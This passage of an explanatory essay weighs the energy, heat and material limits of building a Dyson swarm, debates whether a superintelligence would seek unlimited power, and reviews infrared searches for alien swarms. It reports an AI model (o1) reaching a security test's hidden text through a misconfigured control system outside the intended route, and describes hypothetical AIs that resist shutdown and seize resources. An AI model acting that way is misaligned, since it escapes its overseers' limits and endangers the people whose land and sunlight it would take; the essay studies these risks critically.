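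On these numbers, one square kilometre of panels at Mercury would supply about 3 GW, of which 0.3 GW would go into launches. In five years, that would lift about 5 million tonnes, enough for about 680 km² of collectors. The loop runs so fast because the collector area would multiply by about 680 every five years. Six rounds, or 30 years, would give more than enough to surround the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg's own calculation gives 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four.

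The calculation includes only energy and processing time. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that mines, launchers and factories can grow as fast as the power supply, doubling about every six months. They base this on the broader assumption that people will be able to automate any task, including building more machines, and to copy anything nature does, including self-replication. They expect such technology to be available "over the next few millennia", so the 31 years would begin only once it existed.

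Slower machines could still finish the swarm in about a century. Going from 1 km² of collectors to a complete sphere takes about 55 doublings. If industry on Mercury doubled once a year, roughly Binder's estimate for an economy run by machines, the swarm would take about 55 years. With a doubling every two years, it would take about 110.

Heat is a more serious objection. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post, calculates that if the Sun's entire output ended up as heat on Mercury, the surface would have to reach 97,000 K to radiate it away. Machines would melt at far lower temperatures, so the temperature they can survive limits how fast anyone can deliver power to the planet. The next table applies the post's method, assuming that every joule spent lifting material releases another joule of heat on the ground.

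| Surface temperature | Time to lift all of Mercury |
|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 13,000 years |
| 2,000 K (rock and iron are molten) | 840 years |
| 3,000 K (iron is close to boiling) | 170 years |
| 4,000 K (the most heat-resistant material known melts) | 50 years |

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that only a tenth of the power goes into lifting, which could mean up to nine times as much heat and a process that takes up to nine times as long. Their figure of 31 years is therefore not credible for the whole planet.

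But a swarm doesn't need all of Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg themselves think the most likely collector is a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by struts. Enough iron film to surround the Sun would weigh only 0.1% as much as Mercury. Allowing ten times that weight for struts and engines, builders would need 1% of the planet. They could lift that much in about 220 years with the surface at 1,000 K, though the machines would have to work at over 700 °C. The blog post also suggests mining asteroids, which are cold and spread out, so they shed heat easily. The asteroid belt has less than 1% of Mercury's mass, but that is still seven times the weight of the film.

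Collecting as much sunlight as all eight planets would take far less material. Even with the heavier collectors of 3.9 kg/m², a swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun could do this with a mass of about 700 billion tonnes. One asteroid 11 km across and twice as dense as water could supply that if half its material were usable.

### The best case for planets and moons

Planets and moons have advantages over empty space. A computer on the ground can't drift into its neighbours, and a few metres of soil would protect it from radiation. Builders would also have raw materials at hand without having to capture an asteroid.

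The Moon is the most practical candidate. Lifting a kilogram away from it takes about 22 times less energy than from the Earth, and a signal goes there and back in under three seconds. Shams wants to cover half of the Moon with processors and solar panels, partly for energy and partly because he thinks a lunar site would escape regulation on Earth and be hard for rival countries to sabotage. He expects that within about 20 years robots will be able to do any physical task a person can.

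If panels covered half the Moon and turned 25% of the light into electricity, they would supply about 1,600 TW, which is 80 times humanity's present energy use. The waste heat would stay off the Earth. But most of the Moon is dark for two weeks at a time, so the computers would have to stop or draw on enormous batteries or very long cables. Musk's plan avoids the long night by using the Moon only to make and launch satellites.

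*Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm* proposes something similar for Mars. Electromagnetic launchers would put 5.5 billion satellites, built on the surface, into orbit around the planet. Work could start by 2040, and within 50 years the swarm would generate 18.35 TW, as much power as humanity used in 2019. Solar panels in the dense layout that Handmer describes could supply the same power from about 0.5% of the Earth's land, so there seems to be little reason to go to Mars for it.

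Mars makes more sense as a place to get rid of heat. It is so cold that people could release about 30,000 TW there before its average temperature reached the freezing point of water. On Earth, about 670 TW would cause 1 °C of warming. A civilisation that relied on fusion might therefore prefer to put its reactors and computers on Mars. The ground would absorb little of their heat, because heat spreads only about 25 metres through rock in ten years. Nearly all of it would have to radiate from the surface, and radiators in space can do that without a planet.

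Fuel is the strongest reason to go to the outer planets, where sunlight is weak. Jupiter contains more than a million times as much deuterium as the Earth's oceans. Fusing all of it would release as much energy as the Sun does in roughly 2,000 years, compared with about 11 hours for the deuterium in the oceans. Anyone who wanted more power than the Sun gives could use Jupiter's deuterium without anyone having to live there.

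### Would people have to go?

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan has no human workers. According to *How to Build a Dyson Swarm*, Armstrong said in a 2012 lecture that self-replicating robots would do all the building. Speed is part of the reason. If the workforce has to double every six months, machines might manage it, but people can't because they take about 20 years to grow up.

The best reason to send people to Mercury would be to supervise the machines dismantling it. Light takes between 5 and 12 minutes to travel there from Earth, so operators on Earth could not steer the machines directly. A superintelligence could run the site without them, but people might want to watch it from nearby. A few crews in orbit would be enough for that.

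People could also live in the swarm itself, as Dyson imagined, in artificial homes orbiting at a comfortable distance from the Sun. Even a population that had outgrown the Earth would therefore have an alternative to other planets, and breaking up planets for building material would leave fewer to settle.

### What a swarm would do to sunlight on Earth

A complete swarm at Mercury's distance would block nearly all of the Earth's sunlight. The swarm would have to radiate away all the energy it absorbed, and about as much power as before would reach the Earth as infrared, so the planet might not freeze. But plants can't grow on infrared, so most life would still die.

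Collectors around the Sun would lose very little energy by letting the Earth's sunlight through. The Sun is much wider than the Earth, so the beam that lights the whole planet is still about 860,000 km across where it passes Mercury's orbit, but this is only one part in 73,000 of the sphere's area. Every orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit, so builders could not leave a permanent gap, but each collector could turn edge-on for the roughly five hours it spent in the beam.

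The Earth would then receive the swarm's infrared as well as its normal sunlight, almost twice as much power as now. Balbi and Lingam's waste-heat formula gives about 70 °C of warming, though the ground would warm less because the atmosphere would absorb much of the infrared high up. The swarm's radiators would also have to face away from the Earth to keep it habitable. Whether a superintelligence would do this depends on its goals.

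A swarm outside the Earth's orbit would not block the Earth's sunlight, but it would trap heat. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, studied a sphere of solar panels, which would send some of its heat back inwards. A large complete sphere would warm the Earth by 140 °C, according to *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* (Thompson). Peters therefore suggests a partial sphere at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. It would cover 22% of the sky around the Sun, turn 4% of the Sun's output into electricity and warm the Earth by less than 3 °C. It would also take 1.3 × 10²³ kg of silicon, about 40% of Mercury's mass, and Peters told pv magazine that a project on this scale is "absurd and comical", at least today.

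A smaller swarm would hardly affect the Earth. The Sun's brightness already varies by about 0.1% over its 11-year cycle, and a swarm that blocked 0.1% of its light would catch about 19 billion times as much power as humanity uses now.

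## Arguments about what a superintelligence would want

Builders of a Dyson swarm could let the Earth's sunlight through while losing very little energy, and a superintelligence that ran on a few megawatts might never build a swarm. Physics allows either outcome, and which one happens depends on the goals of the AI systems and of the people who own them, so the demand premise is partly a claim about motives.

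### Why almost any goal could call for more energy

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that advanced AI systems would develop certain tendencies unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a lecture transcript, he gives the example of a robot that wants only to play chess. It has a reason to resist being switched off, because it could then play no more chess. It also has a reason to acquire "space, time, free energy and matter", because these would let it play more or better chess. (Free energy is energy that can do useful work.) Its goal gives it no reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

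Omohundro also tried to explain why a machine would be so single-minded. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles, wasting fuel and never ending up better off. He expects a self-improving AI to remove such inconsistencies until it maximises expected utility. Such an agent scores every possible outcome, weights each score by the outcome's probability, and takes the action with the highest total.

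The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave instrumental convergence its name. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, paired it with the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If so, a superintelligence would not automatically have modest tastes, and it might want only to calculate the digits of pi. His case for unlimited demand goes roughly like this:

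1. For most final goals, more energy and matter improve the chance of success or the amount of it.
2. A superintelligence with mature technology could turn energy and matter into almost anything useful, such as faster computers, backup copies or defences.
3. It could build probes that copy themselves, so one successful launch would eventually bring in the resources of many stars.
4. Extra resources would therefore be so cheap that even a slight benefit would justify taking them.
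5. It would keep expanding until physics stopped it.

Bostrom applies this argument to a superintelligence that has no serious rivals. He admits that rivals would complicate the reasoning in ways nobody fully understands. The argument also assumes that nothing in the superintelligence's final goal counts against expansion, and most of the disagreement is about that assumption.

### Would it leave the Earth its sunlight?

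Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rejects some people's hope that a superintelligence might ignore the Earth because the solar system has so much room. In MIRI's 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he compares the Earth's share of the Sun's light, less than a billionth, to $77 of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but he won't do so just because he is rich.

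A superintelligence would lose very little power by leaving the Earth its sunlight. A swarm of solar collectors growing by 15% a year would add that much power in about a tenth of a second. But this doesn't answer Yudkowsky, because a machine that took the Earth's light as well would still end up with slightly more power, so it would need some reason not to take it.

Yudkowsky argues that trade wouldn't guarantee people their sunlight. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything, but he says this result assumes both countries continue to exist. If a superintelligence could produce more with the Earth's sunlight than people could offer in exchange, it would gain more by taking the light. Similarly, horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but that work wasn't always worth the cost of their hay.

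Yudkowsky's argument requires only one superintelligence that wants more than a few gigawatts and that nobody can stop, even if most others would be content with that much. That superintelligence would need at least one goal that it could always serve slightly better with more energy. Yudkowsky thinks this is likely because training may produce a messy mixture of perhaps a hundred goals, and a single unlimited one would be enough. The superintelligence would also have to place no value on life on Earth. He accepts that one that cared about people could easily keep them alive. Human bodies run on about 100 W each, or 800 GW for everyone, which is less than a 200,000th of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

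Yudkowsky describes a security test of OpenAI's model o1 as evidence that AI systems don't take things easy. The model had to break into a program and read hidden text, but the program had failed to start. The model searched the network, found a badly configured control system, and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command that printed the text. Yudkowsky argues that training an AI on harder and harder problems teaches it this kind of persistence. He says the same of the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn although it has no emotions.

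Both examples show persistence at an assigned task, which is different from an unlimited appetite. Stockfish has never tried to acquire a faster computer, as Omohundro's chess robot would. But it has no information about the world beyond the board, so it is poor evidence of how a system with that information would behave.

### Goals that can be satisfied

Some goals seem to need very little energy. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligence that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Building advanced technology or hoarding resources would only delay the delivery.

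Bostrom replies to such examples that an AI can never be completely certain it has met its goal. Suppose an AI wants to make exactly 32 paperclips and has made them. It might have miscounted, so it could use more resources to check its count, and then to check that check. If it is 99.9999% sure and another test would make it 99.99999% sure, the test raises its expected utility by 0.0000009. An agent that maximises expected utility will run the test if this gain is larger than the loss from running it, and Bostrom thinks that loss could be practically zero.

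The same reasoning applies to goals with diminishing returns. Suppose an AI's score for using E terawatts is E/(E + 1), so that it can approach 1 but never reach it:

| Power used | Score | Still to gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 TW | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 TW (humanity's present use) | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 670 TW | 0.9985 | 0.0015 |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 0.999994 | 0.000006 |

An AI with this goal and no other would still want the rest of the Sun's light. It would take more whenever

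q × G > C

where q is the chance that extra energy helps, G is how much it would help and C is everything the AI would lose by taking it. Diminishing returns shrink G towards zero without reaching it, so the answer depends on C. Suppose the AI also lost 0.00001 points by expanding beyond the Earth, perhaps because it cared slightly about people who objected. Once it used all the Earth's sunlight, it would stop there, because the 0.000006 points still to gain would not make up for the loss. Bostrom's conclusion therefore requires C to be almost exactly zero, and an AI with several goals might easily have a larger C than that.

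Another proposal is to build an AI that accepts any result above some threshold instead of looking for the best one. Yudkowsky warns that such an AI might build a second AI that does maximise, since this would also meet the threshold. That could happen, but the first AI would have no particular reason to prefer this plan to stopping, so the design removes the pressure to expand without ruling expansion out.

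### Preferences limited in place or time

Bostrom argues that even an AI that cared only about what happens on Earth could use distant resources to protect its home and to calculate how best to run it. Steeply falling returns would not end this expansion if new resources also became easier to acquire. But the argument works only if the AI doesn't mind what happens elsewhere. An AI that preferred to leave other worlds untouched would have a reason not to expand.

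An impatient AI would value later rewards less. Bostrom points out that it would also care less about resources spent later, so a probe launched in a hundred million years could look as worthwhile then as one launched now. This leaves out the delay between spending resources on a probe and benefiting from it. If the AI valued everything 5% less for each year of delay, a reward from a solar collector after five years would keep 77% of its value. A reward from a probe that took a century to reach another star would keep only 0.6%, so it would have to be worth about 170 times the resources spent on the probe. A whole star might well be worth that much. Ordinary impatience therefore wouldn't stop an AI from building around the Sun, and might not stop it from going to nearby stars.

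A deadline would be more effective, because an AI that must meet its goal by tonight gains nothing from a project on the Mercury study's 31-year schedule. Most of today's requests to AI agents are similarly short-term, though an owner could also ask for something open-ended, such as the highest possible profit.

### Would people control how much gets built?

In the near future, people decide how many data centres to build and could stop, but Yudkowsky expects competition to prevent this. He imagines an AI that runs away to live quietly in a forest on one solar panel. He writes that OpenAI would regard such a system as a failure and replace it, and that if OpenAI gave up, Meta or a startup would carry on. Binder makes a similar point about countries competing to build robot factories.

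Commercial pressure favours AI that works hard on what customers ask for, not AI that takes its owner's land and sunlight. Companies would pay a great deal for a tireless system that stopped when told to. Yudkowsky doubts that developers can reliably make a system tireless without risking that it won't stop when told. He proposes an international treaty that shuts down all development of superintelligence, so even he treats an AI takeover of land and sunlight as avoidable, provided governments act before anyone builds a superintelligence.

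The philosopher David Thorstad is more hopeful about training. His *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses an example in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer quickly gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments faster. When he put the idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, it refused because its aim would be to save lives and prevent suffering. He concludes that an AI with a good grasp of human morality is much less likely to take an instruction so literally. But a model's answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of how it would act with real power.

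Thorstad accepts that AI systems can learn the wrong goals. One system, trained to harvest trees where they were plentiful, cut down the whole forest when placed in new surroundings. He argues that such failures mostly occur in very simple systems trained in narrow settings, and that broader training makes them rarer. Yudkowsky's o1 example involves a much more capable system, though its behaviour was far less extreme. Neither example settles how training would shape a superintelligence that no longer needed anyone's permission.

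### Does instrumental convergence hold?

Several philosophers question the theory, pointing out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Gallow says that being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Energy may likewise be useful for almost any goal, but an AI would still have to weigh the effort and risk of getting it.

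Defenders sometimes reply that a superintelligence would find these costs low. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can say what is costly to an AI without knowing its desires. For example, an AI that loved calculating pi might hate spending any time building solar panels.

He then tests the theory mathematically by imagining a superintelligence whose desires are picked at random, with no outcome favoured over any other. In a single choice between two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either one. With n actions, it has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing any particular one, or at least 25% when there are three. This already makes it hard to predict that such an AI would seize resources.

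Gallow does find that the AI would lean towards actions that leave less to chance, and that in many cases it would keep its present desires. It would also favour actions that leave more choices open. Suppose it can take one prize today or wait for nine others, one a day. If it is equally likely to prefer any of the ten, it has only a 10% chance of liking today's prize best, so it will probably wait.

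This last tendency seems to be a reason to gather energy, which keeps many options open. Gallow warns against this inference. Under some conditions, an AI with random desires would rather play Russian roulette and have further choices if it survived than take a safe option that left it none. But energy differs from an arbitrary prize because it has so many uses. Bostrom's argument depends on that versatility, which a model omits if it treats "get more energy" as just another action.

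In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney defines an agent's power by the range of outcomes it can bring about, and with what probabilities. He proves that if one option widens that range in every direction, an agent that maximises expected utility will almost certainly choose it, whatever the agent wants. Gaining energy and computing might roughly fit this description.

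Such an agent would even accept some danger in exchange for more power. If it values its position at U₁ with the extra power, U₀ without it and D after a disaster, it will accept any probability of disaster p below

p = (U₁ − U₀)/(U₁ − D)

If success has a utility of 0.90 (U₁), the status quo 0.89 (U₀) and disaster 0 (D), a superintelligence that maximises expected utility would accept up to about a 1.1% chance of disaster to gain 0.01. This calculation is the basis for the claim that a small gain can justify taking more resources.

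Tarsney cautions that real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others, so nobody can say which option gives more power without knowing the agent's goals. He also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, although he is sceptical of the argument that any highly developed agent must do so. His result is most useful for predicting the behaviour of an agent that has a good chance of near-absolute power. An AI might be in that position if it could already build a swarm without resistance, but not if it still had to bargain for grid connections.

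Thorstad argues that proving AIs would want some power does not prove they would want enough to ruin humanity. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it, because they also care about fairness and other people. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs to states, which often seek power without destroying every competitor. Likewise, an AI could want another 10 GW without wanting all of the Sun's energy.

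Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and doubts that existing accounts support the frightening version of his argument. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that a rational agent must preserve its present goals. An AI that let its goals change might abandon a project as slow as building a swarm before finishing it.

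Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* called existential catastrophe the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence. The critics have shown that instrumental convergence alone doesn't establish this, but not that such an AI would be safe. Gallow himself says that only careful research into the desires of future AI systems can settle the matter.

### The case for waiting

Even an AI that wanted to do as much computing as possible might choose to wait. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, known as Landauer's limit, falls with temperature, and the universe is cooling as it expands. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate that the radiation that fills space will cool from about 3 K today to 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K in roughly 1.4 trillion years. A joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits. They suggest that advanced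 civilisations may be "aestivating", or lying dormant until the universe cools, as some animals do through a hot summer.

Their practical estimates are lower. Below about 10⁻⁸ K, further cooling stops reducing errors in stored data, because quantum effects become the main cause of those errors. The radiation will cool to that temperature in some 270 billion years, and a joule would then still do about 300 million times as much computation as it does now.

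Waiting would greatly reduce the need for power. Sandberg and colleagues describe a civilisation that controls a supercluster of galaxies and runs at 10⁻⁸ K on about 10 GW, less than AI-focused data centres used in 2025. It would not need to surround the stars with collectors while it waited, because a star typically loses less than 0.1% of its mass as light over its life. If the civilisation could later turn the remaining mass into energy, it could let the stars shine, and the Earth could keep its sunlight for a long time.

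Sandberg and colleagues expect a civilisation to spread out and secure its raw materials before going dormant. They also consider civilisations with limited goals that stay where they are. Once the universe has cooled, the Earth's mass alone could power more computing than the whole observable universe could today. Staying put would still be risky if more ambitious civilisations were on their way.

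Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that there is no need to wait. A computer has to put the disorder from its erased bits somewhere, but that doesn't have to be the radiation in space. Suppose it has one hot object and one cold one. An engine running between them can power the erasing and push the disorder into the colder object until both reach the same temperature. The number of bits this can erase is

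N = (S_max − S)/(k ln 2)

where S is the objects' present entropy, S_max is the most they could hold with the same energy, and k is Boltzmann's constant. The temperature of space does not appear in the formula, so an efficient civilisation loses nothing by computing now as long as it doesn't let heat escape into space.

Bennett and colleagues argue that a civilisation has a reason to wait only after it controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every difference in temperature. Until then, the cooling of space is an extra reason to expand. A civilisation could trap radiation in a large container and later exploit the temperature difference between that radiation and something else, so even cold, inert matter would be worth having. The two papers differ on when to compute, but both give an AI that wants unlimited computing a reason to gather matter early. An AI with limited goals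 would not have this reason.

### Choosing to expand

People might also decide to spread through space because they think it is right. Utilitarians want the world to contain as much well-being as possible, and Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* calculates how many potential lives they would count as lost through delay. Our local supercluster has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay would lose about 10¹⁴ potential lives. If people's minds ran on computers instead, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

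He concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny fraction of what is possible, whereas extinction wastes all of it. By his estimate, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares take a similar view in a footnote to their book on superintelligence, quoted in Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*. They hope that life from Earth will eventually fill the stars, but they don't want anyone to risk suicide by rushing.

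The calculation depends on the idea that creating happy people makes the world better. Thorstad cites philosophers, including Jan Narveson and Johann Frick, who deny this. In their view, it is good to make people happy, but nobody is worse off for never having existed, so leaving a galaxy empty is no loss. Anyone who holds this view has to explain why creating someone who was sure to be miserable would still be wrong. David Benatar, whom Thorstad also cites, worries about such people, since a larger population could contain far more suffering.

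Even someone who accepts Bostrom's view of future people may reject his way of adding them up. A theory that compares 10²⁹ possible lives a second with the eight billion people alive today can justify almost any sacrifice by the living, even for a tiny chance of success. Many people would take that as evidence against the theory. They might think the living have rights that no number of possible lives can outweigh, including the right to keep the planet they live on.

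People's wishes may matter more than any theory. *On Eating the Sun*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that people will dismantle the Sun even if they remain in charge. A commenter predicted instead that under any reasonably democratic government, most people would want to live on Earth in their own bodies and have children there. On that view, dismantling the Sun would require something like a fanatical dictatorship. Nobody has seriously asked the public, but the commenter's guess seems reasonable for the next few generations.

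### Who "humanity" is

The claim that AI will force humanity to colonise planets assumes that humanity acts as a single group. If people remain in control, they can decide how much AI to build and where to put it. Some may act on their own values in settling other planets, either because they want to live on Mars or because they think they have a duty to fill the galaxy.

It is also possible that nobody makes the decision. Companies and countries might keep building because each is afraid of falling behind, while everyone else has to live with the heat, the land use and the prices. "Force" would be a fair word for what happens to those people, but the pressure would come from competition between the builders, and a treaty could remove it without changing the AI's energy needs.

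If a superintelligence took control, people could lose the Earth altogether, but this would not lead them to colonise other planets. An AI that did not care about people would have no reason to take them anywhere, and one that cared about their wishes could avoid blocking the Earth's sunlight.

Only an AI that valued human lives but not human homes would have a motive to move everyone. Lifting eight billion people out of the Earth's gravity would take, in principle, as much energy as the planet receives from the Sun in about three and a half minutes. Growing their food under lamps might take 80 TW, or about a two-thousandth of the Earth's sunlight. But an AI trying to save sunlight would probably put people in compact artificial habitats, because if it gave them a planet, it would have to give up that planet's sunlight too.

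## Telescope searches for civilisations that use a star's power

If growing energy use regularly drove civilisations to capture all of their star's energy, another civilisation would probably have done it by now. Many stars are billions of years older than the Sun, so any species on their planets could have had a long head start. Astronomers have searched for the waste heat of such civilisations since the 1980s and have not confirmed any.

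### The infrared signature

In the long run, a civilisation has to get rid of as much energy as it collects and generates, as *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014) points out. Searchers write this balance as

α + ε = γ + ν

where each term is a share of the starlight available:

- α is the starlight that the civilisation absorbs.
- ε is energy it generates in other ways, such as fusion.
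- γ is the waste heat it gives off.
- ν is energy that leaves in some other form, such as radio beams.

Most searches assume that ε and ν are tiny, so the waste heat equals the starlight absorbed.

The temperature of the swarm determines which wavelengths to search. An object's brightest wavelength, in micrometres (µm), is about 2,900 divided by its temperature in kelvin. The Sun's surface is about 5,800 K, so the Sun is brightest at 0.5 µm, in visible light. A flat black collector at the Earth's distance from the Sun settles at about 330 K if it radiates from both faces, so it glows most strongly at about 9 µm, in the mid-infrared.

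That glow is much easier to notice than the missing starlight. Suppose a swarm at 300 K catches a tenth of the light of a Sun-like star. The star would look 10% dimmer, which could easily pass for ordinary variation between stars. But a star emits very little of its light at 12 µm, and at that wavelength the swarm would be about 65 times as bright as the star.

Warm dust also absorbs starlight and re-emits it in the infrared, so young stars, colliding planets and galaxies full of new stars can all look much like a swarm. Astronomers have to rule out dust before they can treat an infrared excess as possible evidence of a swarm.

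### Searching whole galaxies

In 2010, NASA's WISE satellite mapped the whole sky at 3.4, 4.6, 12 and 22 µm. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (Griffith, Wright and colleagues, 2015) used its data to look for civilisations that had spread through entire galaxies. The search followed Michael Hart's 1975 argument that a species able to travel between stars could fill its galaxy in a small fraction of the galaxy's age, so nearly every galaxy should be either empty or full.

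WISE could see about 100,000 galaxies as more than points of light. Griffith and colleagues removed image faults and foreground stars, inspected tens of thousands of pictures by eye, and picked out the 563 reddest sources. They then modelled each one as a mixture of old stars and waste heat. This overestimates the waste heat because it includes the glow of natural dust. Even so, no galaxy appeared to turn more than 85% of its starlight into waste heat. Fifty appeared to turn more than 50% into waste heat, but these are probably dusty galaxies forming stars very quickly.

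The search found no such civilisation in 100,000 galaxies, which means, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3 galaxies in 100,000 contain a civilisation using over 85% of its galaxy's starlight. A civilisation using 30% could have been mistaken for dust.

Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, looked for swarms that take smaller shares of a galaxy's starlight. They studied 129 nearby galaxies, using measurements at up to 24 wavelengths from the ultraviolet to the mid-infrared. Their model fits stars, dust, black holes and swarms together, and requires any swarm to remove as much starlight as it adds in infrared light. They tested it by adding simulated swarms to the real data. In half of the elliptical galaxies, which contain little dust, the model could recognise swarms that took only 4–5%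 of the starlight. In spiral galaxies, the swarms had to take about 20%.

None of the real galaxies needed a swarm to explain its light. If a share f of all galaxies had swarms, and the model could recognise them in N of the galaxies studied, the chance of finding none would be (1 − f)ᴺ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the largest plausible share:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

The model detected 112 of the imaginary swarms that took 25% of the starlight, so probably fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have such swarms. It detected only 19 of the swarms that took 5%, which raises the limit to 14.6% for those. The newer search is much more sensitive than the WISE survey, but its sample is too small to show that such civilisations are very rare.

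### Seven candidates among five million stars

A civilisation that covered only its own star would be invisible in a survey of galaxies. Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University in Sweden, looks for such civilisations among nearby stars. Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, combined WISE data with near-infrared measurements and distances from the European satellite Gaia. They compared the stars with 220,745 models of stars with swarms that had temperatures of 100 to 700 K and caught at least 10% of the starlight.

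| Stage of the search | Stars left |
|---|---|
| Within about 1,000 light years | about 5 million |
| Detected by WISE at both 12 and 22 µm | about 320,000 |
| Brightness fits a model with a swarm | 11,243 |
| Not inside a dust cloud, according to a neural network | 5,732 |
| No sign of youth, strong variability or unreliable data | 5,137 |
| Clear signal at both infrared wavelengths | 368 |
| No obvious problem in the images | 7 |

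At the last stage, 328 of the 368 stars turned out to be blends, in which light from a neighbouring object had mixed with the star's. WISE is prone to this because its images are blurry. At 22 µm, it spreads a point of light over about 12 arcseconds, or 1/300 of a degree.

The seven survivors, labelled A to G, are all M dwarfs, which are small, cool stars. Their infrared light could come from swarms at 100 to 275 K that catch 3% to 16% of the starlight. Dust could not easily explain the light, because astronomers have rarely seen so much warm dust around mature M dwarfs. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) later examined the seven stars and three similar ones, H to J, in *Project Hephaistos* and found nothing unusual about the stars themselves.

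### Galaxies behind the stars

Radio surveys gave the first strong clue that background galaxies were contaminating the observations of some candidates. *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) reported radio sources within about 5 arcseconds of candidates A, B and G. M dwarfs rarely produce steady radio emission strong enough to detect, but galaxies with active black holes often do.

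*High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere* (Ren, Garrett and Siemion, 2025) reports follow-up observations of G with networks of linked radio telescopes. They revealed a distant galaxy with an active black hole, more than 5 arcseconds from the star, but no radio emission from the star itself. The light WISE recorded is centred on the star at the two shorter wavelengths but shifts towards the galaxy at 12 and 22 µm. The supposed waste heat therefore comes from the galaxy, which is probably a hot dust-obscured galaxy ("hot DOG"). Dust in such galaxies hides nearly all their visible light but glows brightly in the infrared.

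Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, used the James Webb Space Telescope to settle two more cases, D and E. They found a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. A swarm would have been within about 0.01 arcseconds of its star, too close for the telescope to separate the two. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, checked the other candidates against older images.

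| Candidate | What astronomers have found | Background object? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Radio source nearby | Probably |
| B | Radio source at the same position | Yes |
| C | Near-infrared object 3.5 arcseconds away | Yes |
| D | Galaxy in Webb images | Yes |
| E | Galaxy in Webb images | Yes |
| F | Nothing so far | Unknown |
| G | Galaxy with an active black hole | Yes |

Only F has no sign of a background object, but this is weak evidence in its favour, because the older images showed no problem with D either.

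Suazo and colleagues considered this problem but underestimated it. They calculated that about 1.2 stars in 100,000 would have a suitable galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds, and applied that rate only to stars WISE had detected at 12 and 22 µm. Zackrisson and colleagues point out that a faint star may be on that list only because a galaxy behind it supplied the infrared light. Applying the rate to all five million stars gives about 60 chance alignments. Other stages of the search would have removed many of these, but a handful of false candidates would still be unsurprising. Known hot dust-obscured galaxies (hot DOGs) are roughly 16 times too scarce to explain all seven candidates, but existing counts cover mostly brighter galaxies, and fainter ones should be more common.

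### What the absence of detections implies

The number of swarms a search should find is at most

N × t × s × v

where N is the number of stars searched, t is the share of stars that ever produce a technological civilisation, s is the share of those civilisations that build a large swarm, and v is the chance that the swarm is still running when the light we see leaves the star. If one star in a million produced a civilisation, and all of them built swarms that lasted, there would be about five among the five million stars of Project Hephaistos. If only one star in a billion did, the expected number would be 0.005, and finding none would say nothing about what civilisations do with their technology.

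The searches are therefore evidence against civilisations being common, long-lived and very bright all at once, but they don't show which of these conditions fails. They can't show that technological life is rare, because it might be common and use modest amounts of energy.

The galaxy survey is much stronger evidence against civilisations that spread from star to star. It covers some 10 million billion stars, assuming about 100 billion per galaxy. If one star in a billion had produced a civilisation that spread across its whole galaxy, every galaxy in the survey would be occupied.

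Neither kind of search could detect a civilisation that uses only a tiny fraction of its star's power. The weakest swarm in the Hephaistos models catches a tenth of its star's light, which for the Sun would be about 2 trillion times humanity's present energy use. A civilisation that covered all eight planets of a solar system like ours with collectors would catch about 24 million times less light than that swarm. The galaxy could therefore contain many civilisations that have settled several planets, and these surveys would have missed all of them.

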